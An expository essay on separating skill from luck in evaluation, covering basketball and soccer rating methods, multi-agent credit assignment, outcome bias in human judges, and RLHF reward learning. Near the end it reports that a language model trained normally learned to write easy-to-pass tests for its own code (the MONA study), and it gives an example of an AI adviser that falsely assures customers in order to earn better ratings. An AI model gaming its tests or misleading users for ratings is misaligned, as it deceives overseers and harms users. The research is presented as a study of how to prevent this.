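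These scores show that the split helps a program learn, but not that it correctly divides any particular return between skill and luck. Testing that would require a game in which researchers could calculate the true division.

Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, connect this work to the poker estimators. Subtracting each action's advantage from the rewards removes the noise from the policy's own random choices. The average return stays the same because a policy's advantages average to zero. AIVAT does the same for a program whose strategy the evaluator knows.

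### When luck is skill that nobody recorded

In the MinAtar results, estimating luck improved the score on Space Invaders even though nothing random happens in that version of the game. Pan and Schölkopf attribute this to the agent not seeing everything that determines what happens next, which makes some events look random to it.

The follow-up examines this more closely in BattleZone, in which the player drives a tank with a limited view of its surroundings. Pan and Schölkopf measured how unpredictable the next screen seemed to two agents. The game appeared much more random to the agent that could see only the last four frames than to the one with a longer memory. In Pong, where the whole court is visible, there was hardly any difference. Both BattleZone agents were playing the same game, so the extra "luck" was information that the agent with the shorter memory lacked.

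The same thing happens when an evaluator's records leave out part of a player's skill. Suppose a model of base stealing uses a 75% success rate for everyone, and a fast runner succeeds 85% of the time. With the earlier run values, the runner's speed adds an average of 0.087 runs per attempt, or 3.5 runs over 40 attempts, which the model will count as luck. Similarly, an AI agent that checks whether a server is running before sending it a request will fail less often than one that doesn't, but if the log shows only the requests, the difference will look like luck.

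How much of an outcome counts as luck also depends on how the evaluator describes the action. If he records only that a soccer player shot, then hitting the bottom corner counts as luck. If he also records where the player aimed, choosing the corner becomes part of the decision, but hitting it is still luck. If he includes the ball's speed and direction as it left the player's foot, the player gets credit for striking it well, and the remaining luck is mostly in what the goalkeeper does. An evaluator who wants to judge only the decision may leave execution out, but he shouldn't call it luck.

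Better models of uncertainty solve only part of the problem. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Player Evaluation in Sports Game*, try to separate the randomness of hockey and soccer from gaps in what their model has learned. The model predicts a range of results for each action and discards predictions for situations unlike those in its training data, such as a hockey shot from a team's own end of the rink. This guards against unreliable predictions in rare situations, but it doesn't help if the data contain thousands of similar shots and never show how well the players struck them. The model will then treat differences in technique as part of the game's randomness.

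One way to check the model is to see whether a player's luck lasts. If the model is correct, his luck should average zero over time, so luck that stays positive for years suggests that the model is missing something. But this check is slow. The fast runner's 3.5 runs are only about 1.5 standard deviations above what the model expects in a season, and he would need four such seasons to reach 2.9 standard deviations. Even then, the evaluator would know only that the model was wrong about him, not whether the cause was his speed or years of running against catchers with weak arms.

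## Dividing credit among teammates

A base runner's record depends partly on the catchers he runs against, and in most team sports nearly everyone on the field affects everyone else. Teammates and opponents are part of a player's circumstances, just as the score is, but they act at the same time as he does. Suppose a basketball possession rises in value from 1.0 to 1.3 points while one player dribbles, another blocks a defender's path and a third draws his defender away from the basket. The team gained 0.3 points, but subtracting the two values doesn't show how much each player contributed.

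Many models credit the whole change to the player with the ball. Xarles and colleagues trace this to event data, which leave out runs and positioning at the same moment.

### Plus-minus and its corrections

A player's *plus-minus* is the points his team scored while he was playing, minus the points it conceded. It requires no record of individual actions, so it reflects everything he did that affected the score, including things nobody wrote down, but also everything the other players did. Rosenbaum (2004), in *Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win*, notes that a weak starter whose fellow starters are excellent will usually have a very good plus-minus. Comparing the team's results with and without him doesn't solve this, because it measures him against his own substitutes.

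Rosenbaum's article was the first detailed public account of *adjusted plus-minus*, which estimates all the players' ratings together. He divided two National Basketball Association (NBA) seasons into stretches without substitutions, more than 60,000 a season, and fitted this equation:

margin = home advantage + home players' ratings − away players' ratings + noise

A player's rating estimates how much a team's scoring margin, in points per 100 possessions, would improve if he replaced an average player and the other nine players on the court stayed the same.

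Josephs and Upton (2024), in *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus*, give a small example. A team of five plays a ten-minute game with three players on the court at a time:

| Line-up | Minutes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | +3 |
| A, B, D | 3 | +2 |
| C, D, E | 2 | −1 |
| B, D, E | 1 | −2 |
| A, B, E | 1 | 0 |

Ignoring the opponents, three methods give these ratings:

| Player | Plus-minus | Adjusted | Regularised |
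|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | 2 | 1.64 |
| B | +3 | 0 | 0.35 |
| C | +2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| D | −1 | 0 | −0.12 |
| E | −3 | −2 | −1.78 |

The adjusted ratings come from comparing line-ups. When A and B were on the court, the team did one point better with C than with D, so C's rating is one point higher than D's. B has a better plus-minus than C but a lower adjusted rating, because he spent most of his time alongside A.

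The regression has very little evidence for separating A from B. A never played without B, and B played without A for only one minute, which the team lost by two points. One more basket in that minute would have tied it and made the adjusted ratings 0 for A and 2 for B.

If they had never played apart, the data would show only that their ratings add up to 2. Ratings of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 10 and −8 would fit equally well, however many games the two played together.

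*Regularised* adjusted plus-minus deals with this by penalising large ratings. Sill (2010), in *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*, chooses the ratings w that minimise

Σ pᵢ (tᵢ − predicted margin)² + λ Σ w²

where tᵢ is the margin in stretch i, pᵢ is the number of possessions it lasted and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the inseparable pair, ratings of 1 and 1 have a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2 (times λ), while 2 and 0 have a penalty of 4. The method therefore gives both players the same rating. *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer* (2017) considers this the right answer for two central defenders who always play together. It's a reasonable default, but the equal split comes from the penalty and not from the games. A star and a passenger who always played together would also get equal ratings.

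The penalty is equivalent to assuming, before any games take place, that players' ratings follow a bell curve centred on zero. λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of that curve. Sill's best settings imply a standard deviation of about 3 points, which puts 95% of players between −6 and +6. A player with little data gets a rating close to the centre, as in Powers's calculation for batters.

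Sill tested the ratings on games from March and April 2009. The typical error in predicting the final margin was:

| Method | One season of data | Three seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted | 12.76 points | 12.01 points |
| Regularised | 11.54 points | 11.47 points |

The unregularised ratings from one season predicted games less accurately than guessing the average home margin every time, which would have given an error of 12.58. Regularisation also changed individual ratings a great deal, moving Steve Blake from the 22nd percentile of players to the 73rd.

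Zhou and Guan (2026), in *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics*, point out that these predictions used the actual line-ups and possessions from the test games, which nobody knows beforehand. More fundamentally, the test checks only the total for each line-up, so if two players always appear together, every way of dividing their combined credit predicts the same margins. The most informative evidence comes when players separate, and Zhou and Guan suggest fitting ratings before a player changes teams and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

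Leaving players out of the regression can also move credit to the wrong players. Some versions drop players with few minutes, and *Dummy RAPM* (2026) warns that their contributions may then end up in the ratings of the players who shared the court with them. To correct for this, it counts the dropped players each side had on the court and estimates an effect for that count.

All these ratings also assume that players' contributions simply add up, which is wrong when two players are good only when they play together. Josephs and Upton try adding a separate term for every pair, which puts B ahead of C in their example. But even five players have ten pairs, and a roster of 15 has 105, many of which hardly ever play together.

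A related objection is that good players may improve their teammates. Ghimire, Ehrlich and Sanders (2020) argue in *Measuring individual worker output in a complementary team setting* that adjusted plus-minus is designed to divide a team's success among its players, but doesn't account for a player who increases that success and so increases the amount credited to his teammates too.

### Crediting a pass that nobody made

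A defender who stands in the right place can discourage a dangerous pass, but the event log will record only the harmless pass made elsewhere. Plus-minus may reflect the benefit of such positioning over a season, but it can't measure the defender's contribution to that particular play.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Better Prevent than Tackle*, try to divide credit among soccer defenders with a system called DEFCON. They estimate expected possession value before and after each attacking action and credit the defending team with the negative of the change. They then split that amount among the defenders according to *responsibility*, each defender's estimated chance of winning the ball if the action failed.

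In one of their examples, a defender intercepts a pass that had a 54.8% chance of success, and the interception is worth 0.0190 goals to his team. They reason that the defenders' positions had already lowered the pass's chance from 100% to 54.8%, and the interception removed the rest. So the interceptor gets 54.8% of the value, and all the defenders, including the interceptor, share the other 45.2% in proportion to their responsibility. In total, the interceptor receives 0.012 goals, while a teammate who never touched the ball but had 46.7% of the responsibility receives 0.004.

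If the attackers complete a pass that makes their position worse, DEFCON treats the defence as having deterred something better. Suppose a back-pass lowers the attack's value by 0.010. The passer had two more threatening options:

| Option | Value if completed | Value allowing for failure | Difference | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through ball | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.0075 |
| Cross | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0025 |

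Each option's share is proportional to the difference, which is large when the pass would be dangerous but the defenders make it unlikely to succeed. A defender with 60% of the responsibility for the through ball and 20% for the cross gets 0.0045 for the first and 0.0005 for the second, or 0.005 in total.

This rule gives the defence the full 0.010 whatever the reason for the back-pass, even if the passer failed to see an open teammate.

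Kim and colleagues used 564 matches from the top Dutch league, training on one season and testing on the next. When a defender won the ball, the model had given him the highest responsibility 50% of the time. The researchers also compared the ratings with players' market values. For the 46 central defenders who played regularly, the correlations were:

| Rating per 90 minutes | Correlation with market value |
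|---|---|
| Credit for interceptions and blocks | −0.60 |
| Avoiding penalties for attacks conceded | 0.75 |
| Net credit | 0.56 |

Kim and colleagues explain the negative figure by noting that defenders on weak teams face more attacks and so make more interceptions. But differences in how often teams are attacked could also explain their best result. Defenders on strong teams face fewer attacks, so they concede less, and strong teams also tend to have expensive players. Five of the six central defenders with the smallest penalties played for PSV Eindhoven, Ajax or Feyenoord. Comparing defenders within the same team, or following them when they change teams, would help separate their own work from their teammates'.

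*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026) estimates action values for all 22 players. It treats each possession as a game in which every player chooses an action. A player without the ball can move in one of eight directions or stand still. The model learns from recorded matches what rewards tend to follow each choice. The rewards depend on shots, where possession ends and whether the ball is in the attacking third of the field, with weights the researchers set by hand.

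The study used 95 matches from Japan's top league, 40 of them for testing. An earlier method, which estimates each player's values separately, rated running forward as the best choice in 99.21% of situations for attackers without the ball. That can't be right, since attackers often need to hold back or move sideways. With the new method, no direction was rated best in more than 17.63% of situations.

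Variety alone is weak evidence, because choosing among the nine options at random would produce even more variety. The methods also differ in their rewards and training, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. Across 20 teams, average action values correlated at 0.29 with the season's expected goals, but with so few teams, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

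Ide and colleagues don't consider the defensive values reliable yet, because the model's description of the situation leaves out details such as the shape of the defensive line. Another problem is that when the attackers shoot, every defender receives the same penalty, whether he was marking the shooter or standing on the far side of the field.

In basketball, *HoopEval* (Wang, Fu and colleagues) uses tracking data and reinforcement learning to divide a possession's result into values for individual decisions, with and without the ball.

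### Three ways to divide a shared reward

Teams of AI agents often receive a single reward for their joint result. If every agent learns from that reward alone, an agent that did well gets punished for a teammate's mistake. Researchers in *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which trains several agents together, have developed ways to give each agent its own learning signal.

A *difference reward*, an idea that David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed, is the team's reward minus what the team would have received if one agent had taken some default action instead:

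Dᵢ = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with agent i's replaced by the default)

The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so any change in its action that raises Dᵢ raises the team's reward by the same amount. To calculate Dᵢ, the trainer needs a simulator or a model that can estimate the result of the replacement. The trainer also has to choose the default, which raises the same questions as choosing a reference player. "Do nothing" and "do what a basic model would do" can give the agent very different amounts of credit.

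Difference rewards work poorly when agents duplicate each other's work. Suppose a coding agent writes a program with a bug, and two reviewing agents both catch it. The team succeeds only if it has the coder and at least one reviewer. If either reviewer were removed, the other would still have caught the bug, so both get a difference reward of zero. If reviewing also carries a small penalty, both may learn to skip it. With only one reviewer, the coder and the reviewer would each get a difference reward of 1, for a total of 2, although the team succeeded only once.

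COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent, replaces the fixed default with the agent's own usual behaviour. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues introduced it in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2018). It holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages over the alternatives that one agent might have chosen:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) · Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by a′)

Here, πᵢ(a′) is the probability that agent i would choose a′. Suppose two agents edit different halves of a program at the same time, and the second makes a poor edit. Given that edit, the first agent's options are:

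| First agent's edit | How often it chooses this | Team's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30% | 50% |
| Quick | 50% | 30% |
| None | 20% | 10% |

The baseline is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.32, so a careful edit gets +0.18. If the pair's average success rate is 60%, an ordinary team-wide advantage would be 0.50 − 0.60, or −0.10. That would discourage the first agent from editing carefully just because its partner did badly.

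During training, COMA needs a critic that takes every agent's action as input and can estimate the results of combinations that may never have occurred. Its estimates for rare combinations can be badly wrong. Averaging over an agent's possible actions is easy when there are only a few, but a language model can write an enormous number of replies, so a trainer would have to sample some. COMA can also miss improvements that require two agents to change at once, because neither agent gets credit for making its change alone.

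*Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divide credit based on the results that every possible subset of the team would achieve. If the agents join one at a time, each agent's credit is the change in the team's result when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders in which the agents could join.

The coder and the two reviewers can join in six orders. A reviewer makes the difference only if it joins after the coder and before the other reviewer, which happens in one order. Each reviewer therefore gets 1/6 of the credit, and the coder gets 4/6. The credits add up to the team's one success, and each reviewer gets some credit even though the other could have replaced it.

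The number of subsets doubles with each new agent, from eight for three agents to 32,768 for 15, so larger teams usually require sampling. Many subsets may also be impossible to observe. A basketball team can't play with two people, so an analyst must decide who fills the empty places and predict how that line-up would do. Jenkins, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for NBA Player Valuation*, uses a neural network to divide team success by Shapley values and reports more stable ratings than regularised plus-minus. Stability is useful but doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, since a method that always split credit equally would also be perfectly stable.

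### Finding the agent that caused a failure

When a team of language-model agents fails, a developer wants to know which agent to fix and where it went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, assembled the Who&When dataset to test whether language models can work this out from the log. It contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

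The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%. The model was better at finding the agent when given the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when it went through the log one step at a time.

Models are better at finding the step that caused a failure when they are asked to reason about alternatives. In *Abduct, Act, Predict*, West, Weng and colleagues (2025) had a model propose a correction to a suspect step and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This raised accuracy at finding the step from 16.7% to 47.5% on the dataset's automatically generated systems, and from 12.1% to 29.3% on the hand-built systems, whose logs are longer. Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so current ones may do better.

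A developer can test a predicted correction by running the task repeatedly from the same saved state, with and without the correction. *AgenTracer* (2025) uses these replays, along with errors inserted into successful runs, to create training examples for a small model that finds faults.

Replaying a run with one correction at a time can miss failures with more than one cause. Suppose a search agent retrieves figures for the wrong year and a calculating agent then misplaces a decimal point. The answer is still wrong if only one mistake is corrected, so by the dataset's definition neither step is decisive. A developer could find both mistakes by also replaying the run with both corrections, and Shapley values would then give each agent half the blame. But with ten suspect steps, there are 1,024 combinations of corrections to run.

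## How people judge luck and circumstance

A statistical model corrects for the starting situation and luck because someone built those corrections into it. A person rating a player or an AI agent has to make them by judgement, and people tend to do this poorly. They give more credit for a decision that turned out well, even when they know the odds and believe that luck shouldn't count.

Psychologists use the term *outcome bias* for people's tendency to judge a decision's quality by its result, even when the result is no evidence of that quality. In reinforcement learning terms, an evaluator asked to estimate an action's advantage lets luck in the state transition affect the estimate.

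Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, point out that a judge often doesn't know what the decision maker knew. If a surgeon examined a patient whom the judge never saw, the patient's death is some evidence that the surgeon saw signs of danger and operated anyway. People can also learn the odds for similar future decisions from outcomes. To demonstrate a bias, a researcher must give the judge all the relevant information the decision maker had and vary only the outcome.

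Stating the odds also separates outcome bias from *hindsight bias*, the tendency to believe after an event that it was more likely than it seemed beforehand. In everyday life the two biases can combine.

### Experiments with known odds

In the first of Baron and Hershey's five experiments, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One decision concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

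Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the failed version higher in 9%. The effect might have been larger if each student hadn't seen both versions, since many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed the bias. All four who said they hadn't taken outcomes into account also showed it.

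Medical cases leave room for suspicion that the physician knew something more. Another experiment therefore used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, which 40 people rated on a scale from −30 to 30. In one of them, a man chooses between $200 and an 80% chance of $300:

| Choice | Result | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the gamble | Wins $300 | 7.5 |
| Takes the gamble | Wins nothing | −6.5 |
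| Takes the $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |
| Takes the $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |

Across all the gambles, winning raised the rating of a risky choice by 9.9 points. Even the result of the option a person had turned down changed ratings by 5.0 points.

People may judge a decision by its result partly because the result draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm. A death on the operating table, for example, would make the risk of death seem a stronger objection to surgery. Baron and Hershey tested this by asking people how important each argument was. People rated the arguments for surgery as more important after a good outcome when a physician had made the decision, but not when the patient had, so this can be only part of the explanation.

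The bias also affects predictions about the decision maker. In one experiment, 29 people rated physicians' competence from 0 to 100, knowing that the physician who made the decision never performed the operation. Good outcomes raised the ratings by 3.4 points, even after the researchers excluded anyone who thought outcomes were relevant to competence. Some of those excluded seemed to regard luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

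In the last experiment, which set outcomes against good reasoning, each of 111 students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for them both. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other, the "mystery deck". In one version of the story, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. A black card suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, so switching makes sense after a black card but not after a red one, and the classmate who lost had therefore made the better choices.

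The students preferred the winner anyway. Of the 29 who read that the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let that classmate make their next choices and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient had decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These differences were 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations of the ratings, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original study. The designs are too different for a strict comparison, but showing each person a single outcome is closer to how people usually encounter decisions.

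Most of Baron and Hershey's students agreed that outcomes shouldn't count, but only 44 people in the replication did, which matters for anyone who writes instructions for raters. The average answer in the replication was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that one definitely should take the outcome into account. For many people, counting the outcome may therefore reflect a different idea of what makes a decision good more than a mistake. Even the 44 who agreed that outcomes shouldn't count rated successful decisions 0.64 standard deviations higher than unsuccessful ones.

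Neither study had a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so they can't show whether success makes people too generous, failure makes them too harsh, or both. *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026) reports experiments in which people made a related error, attributing success and failure too much to skill or effort and too little to chance.

### Shots that hit the post

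Professional evaluators have more experience than students and more to lose from a mistake. But their ordinary judgements are hard to test, because better players tend to get better results. If journalists rate goalscorers highly, they may just have noticed who played well. Researchers need cases in which success and failure come from almost identical performances.

In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) studied soccer shots that hit the goalposts or crossbar. They explain in The Conversation that 10,679 of these shots bounced away and 2,387 went in. They matched each scoring shot with non-scoring shots taken from within 45 centimetres of the same place and found no visible difference in skill or performance between the players.

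Journalists nonetheless gave the scorers much higher ratings for the match, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next one. Neither better play after the goal nor better prospects for the next match explained the difference.

The ratings alone would be weaker evidence, because a journalist who rates a match performance may think that a goal deserves marks however it went in, just as baseball's RE24 credits a batter for what actually happened. The extra playing time is harder to defend, because a coach choosing next week's team should care about how well a player is likely to play. Skill could also play some part in the result, since a ball that strikes the inner side of the post is more likely to go in, but few players can aim that precisely.

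One standard in economics for crediting lucky results is Bengt Holmström's *informativeness principle*, under which an imperfect sign of performance should be rewarded to the extent that it reveals performance. A goal is usually good evidence that a player did something well, but a shot that goes in off the post is hardly better evidence than one that bounces out, so it should earn hardly any more credit.

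Penalty shoot-outs, in which teams take turns at penalty kicks to settle a drawn knockout match, offer a similar test. *Outcome bias in subjective ratings of performance* (Kausel, Ventura and Rodríguez, 2019) used them to study ratings of players because earlier research suggests that the winner of a shoot-out is unrelated to how the teams played during the match. If raters still favour the winners when judging the match, the shoot-out has changed their view of the earlier play.

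### Coaches after close games

NBA coaches have every reason to judge their own decisions well. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, by the economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price, found that they revise their strategy more often after a loss than after a win, even when the margin was too small to reveal much about the team.

Price reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that, in more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after. BYU News' *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again* reports a wider gap, with coaches making changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, but it doesn't define "narrow".

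The economists also looked at luck that a coach could see and adjust for. After certain fouls, a player gets free throws, which are unopposed shots. Teams take about 25 a game and make 75% of them, and a coach has almost no influence over how many the opponents make. In February 2010 the Detroit Pistons lost to the Los Angeles Clippers by six points after making only 10 of 22 free throws, while the Clippers made 22 of 24. At the usual rate, the Pistons would have scored 6.5 more points and the Clippers four fewer, enough for the Pistons to win.

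When opponents make 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach is about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters for the next game. The effect is small, but the extra free throws add only about 2.5 points to the opponents' score. Pregame betting odds had almost no correlation with which team was luckier at free throws, which supports treating the difference as chance.

According to the university's release, hasty changes cost each team about one extra loss a season.

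An earlier version of the study, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), sets out a model of how a biased coach learns. He has two game plans and isn't sure which suits his team. The better plan produces an average margin of h points and the worse one an average of ℓ, with the same standard deviation σ. Suppose the coach has used one plan and seen a margin of P. Bayes' rule tells him to multiply the odds that it's the better plan by

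exp[(h − ℓ)(2P − h − ℓ) / 2σ²]

Once a coach knows the margin, the result adds no information. A biased coach counts the win or loss anyway, so he also multiplies the odds by some number ω after a win and divides them by ω after a loss.

To see the effect, suppose the better plan wins by an average of three points and the worse one loses by three, with a standard deviation of 12. A coach is 55% confident in his plan, and his ω is 1.5. With these invented figures, and leaving out the model's allowance for the better plan changing between games, his confidence afterwards is:

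| Result | Without bias | With bias |
|---|---|---|
| Wins by 1 | 56% | 66% |
| Loses by 1 | 54% | 44% |
| Loses by 20 | 35% | 26% |

An unbiased coach would keep the plan after any loss of less than about five points, while the biased one drops it after every loss. Both would drop it after a heavy defeat, so their decisions differ only after close losses.

This version of the study tested the model on how often teams passed the ball instead of running with it, across 5,661 games of American football over 25 seasons. Teams' passing rates carried over from one week to the next more than twice as strongly after wins as after losses, and the difference remained when the game had been close. Coaches also reacted as much to results they should have expected as to surprises. They changed how the offence played even when the defence had been at fault, so they failed to divide credit among teammates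 as well as to discount luck.

People also abandon good choices after bad luck when they're acting alone. Lefgren and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Ratner and Herbst in which most students chose the investment with the clearly higher expected return. When they could choose again, 23% of those who had done badly switched to the worse investment, compared with 2% of those who had done well.

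Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, confirmed the basketball result and found the same pattern in the top women's league, college basketball and the National Football League, though it had weakened over time in some cases.

Close games make a convincing test because nobody has to measure skill. Teams that win by a point and teams that lose by a point are alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded. But the test covers only close results, so it doesn't show how much the bias distorts judgements of clear successes and failures. It also measures what coaches did rather than what they believed, and a coach might know that a loss was bad luck but still change the line-up because the owner expects him to do something.

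### Should people who rate AI see what happened next?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour, so the model can learn the errors in those judgements. The studies above concern doctors, athletes and coaches, but it seems reasonable to infer that their findings also apply to people who rate AI agents, because the task is much the same. Someone reads about a decision, learns how it turned out and grades it.

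Hiding the outcome from raters would keep it from biasing their grades, but how much this helps depends on how they react to outcomes. If a rater's grades rise and fall in proportion to the result, they will still be right on average, because transition luck averages zero for every action. They will be noisier, though, so the trainer will need more of them.

A rater who reacts mainly to whether something worked, as the coaches reacted to winning or losing, can teach the wrong lesson however many grades he gives. Suppose an agent has to clear old files from a server. It can delete them directly, which usually works but occasionally destroys something important, or it can make a backup first, which sometimes runs out of disk space and achieves nothing. With invented figures:

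| | Deletes directly | Backs up first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 98% | 95% |
| Hours saved by a success | 1 | 1 |
| Hours lost by a failure | 200 | 0 |
| Average hours saved | −3.02 | 0.95 |
| Average grade (+1 if it worked, −1 if not) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The reckless method gets the better average grade even though it loses an average of three hours each time. Even a rater who counted the hours correctly might not notice the loss, since there's a 36% chance that 50 direct deletions would all succeed. A rater who saw only the agent's commands, and knew why backups matter, could mark down the missing backup every time.

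But hiding the outcome forces the rater to predict it, often mainly from what the AI told him. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), which studies AI advisers, including one that helps customers choose products. If customers rate the adviser as soon as the conversation ends, they are rating how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the adviser can raise that expectation by sounding confident or leaving out bad news. Training on such ratings can make customers more satisfied at the time but worse off afterwards.

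Suppose a customer wants a television with a certain feature, and the one in the shop has a 30% chance of having it. Buying it is worth +10 to him if it has the feature and −10 if it doesn't. An honest adviser tells him the odds, and he doesn't buy, which is worth 0. A dishonest adviser says the television certainly has the feature. If the customer is then 95% sure, he expects the purchase to be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = +9 and rates the adviser on that basis, but its actual expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4.

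*RLHS* addresses this by simulating what happens next and showing it to the rater before he rates the AI. In the example, he would learn whether the television had the feature. Liang and colleagues found that models trained this way served users' actual goals better than models trained on immediate ratings. They also argue on theoretical grounds that simulated outcomes can help even when they come from the AI's own model of the world, because the rater no longer depends on a prediction shaped by the AI's advice.

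However, luck still affects ratings made in hindsight. In three simulations out of ten, the television has the feature and the dishonest adviser looks good. His average rating would still be lower than the honest adviser's if customers rated in proportion to what they gained or lost, but outcome bias is some reason to doubt that they would. A simulator could reduce the problem by showing the rater ten possible outcomes instead of one, which would bring his judgement closer to the action's true value. This takes more of his time and depends on the simulator predicting accurately how often such televisions disappoint.

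When raters see outcomes, the agent may arrange the outcome they see, a risk that neither coaches nor customers face to the same degree. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed *MONA*, or myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, to address this. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to take an early step only to obtain undeserved reward later. In one of their experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass.

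*MONA* doesn't let later rewards count towards earlier actions. When the agent takes an action, an overseer forecasts how useful it will be in the long run, and the agent learns from that approval together with any immediate reward. The agent no longer gains by writing weak tests, because the reward for passing them isn't credited to the step of writing them. The overseer's forecast serves as the action value, Q(s,a). Because the overseer makes it before the result is known, a lucky result can't raise it.

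The drawback is that the agent can learn only as much long-term planning as the overseer can recognise. Training will discourage an unusual first step if she sees no merit in it, even if it would make the whole task easier. *MONA* also doesn't protect her from being misled by a single persuasive action. The dishonest adviser would still do well if the overseer knew no more about televisions than the customer did.

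An overseer can use past outcomes to improve her forecasts without grading any single action by its result. If she reviews a thousand server clean-ups and learns that 2% of direct deletions end in disaster, she can give the next direct deletion a lower grade before she knows its outcome. Baron and Hershey allow for this when they say that outcomes can inform beliefs about similar decisions. But she must learn from outcomes the agent couldn't manipulate, because if she learned from programs that had passed the agent's own weak tests, she would come to approve of weak tests.

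## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Before an agent can learn from people's judgements, a program has to turn them into numbers, which requires assuming what the judgements measure. Suppose a rater prefers one of two clips because the agent in it made the best of a bad situation. If the program assumes that raters pick the clip with the better results, it will wrongly treat her sound judgement as evidence that this clip's results were better.

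In RLHF, raters often compare behaviour instead of grading it. A rater watches two short clips and says which she prefers. The program then searches for a reward function, a rule that assigns a reward to every step, that would explain her choices. For this it needs a *preference model*, an assumption about which quantity people compare. The usual models give each clip a score and assume that

P(rater prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(score₂ − score₁))

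The probability that a rater prefers clip 1 is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if clip 1 is two points ahead. The program adjusts the reward function to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The agent then learns to maximize this learned reward.

### Three ways to score a clip

The simplest score is the *partial return*, the reward collected during the clip. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised it in 2017, and most later work has used it. It is like judging a relief pitcher by the runs that score while he is pitching, regardless of how many runners were on base when he came in.

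Two other scores take the situation into account. With V* and Q* for the values under the best possible play, the three quantities are:

- partial return = Σ r
- change in expected return = Σ r + V*(end) − V*(start)
- regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)]

Raters should prefer clips with a high partial return, a high change in expected return, or a low regret. The change in expected return is the value added over the whole clip, with the best possible player as the reference. Regret leaves out transition luck, so the change in expected return equals the luck minus the regret. In a task with no randomness, the change in expected return and regret rank clips from best to worst in the same order.

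Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the regret model and illustrated it with two speeding cars. One car is about to crash when its clip begins and escapes with a scrape. The other begins in safety, and its clip ends just before it hits a brick wall. With invented figures:

| | Car that escapes | Car heading for the wall |
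|---|---|---|
| Value at the start, V* | −5 | 0 |
| Reward during the clip | −5 | 0 |
| Value at the end, V* | 0 | −100 |
| Partial return | −5 | 0 |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −100 |
| Regret | 0 | 100 |

The partial return model predicts that more than 99% of raters will prefer the car heading for the wall, because nothing bad has happened to it yet. The other two models predict the opposite. They give the car that escapes no positive credit, because a perfect driver in its position would also have scraped the wall.

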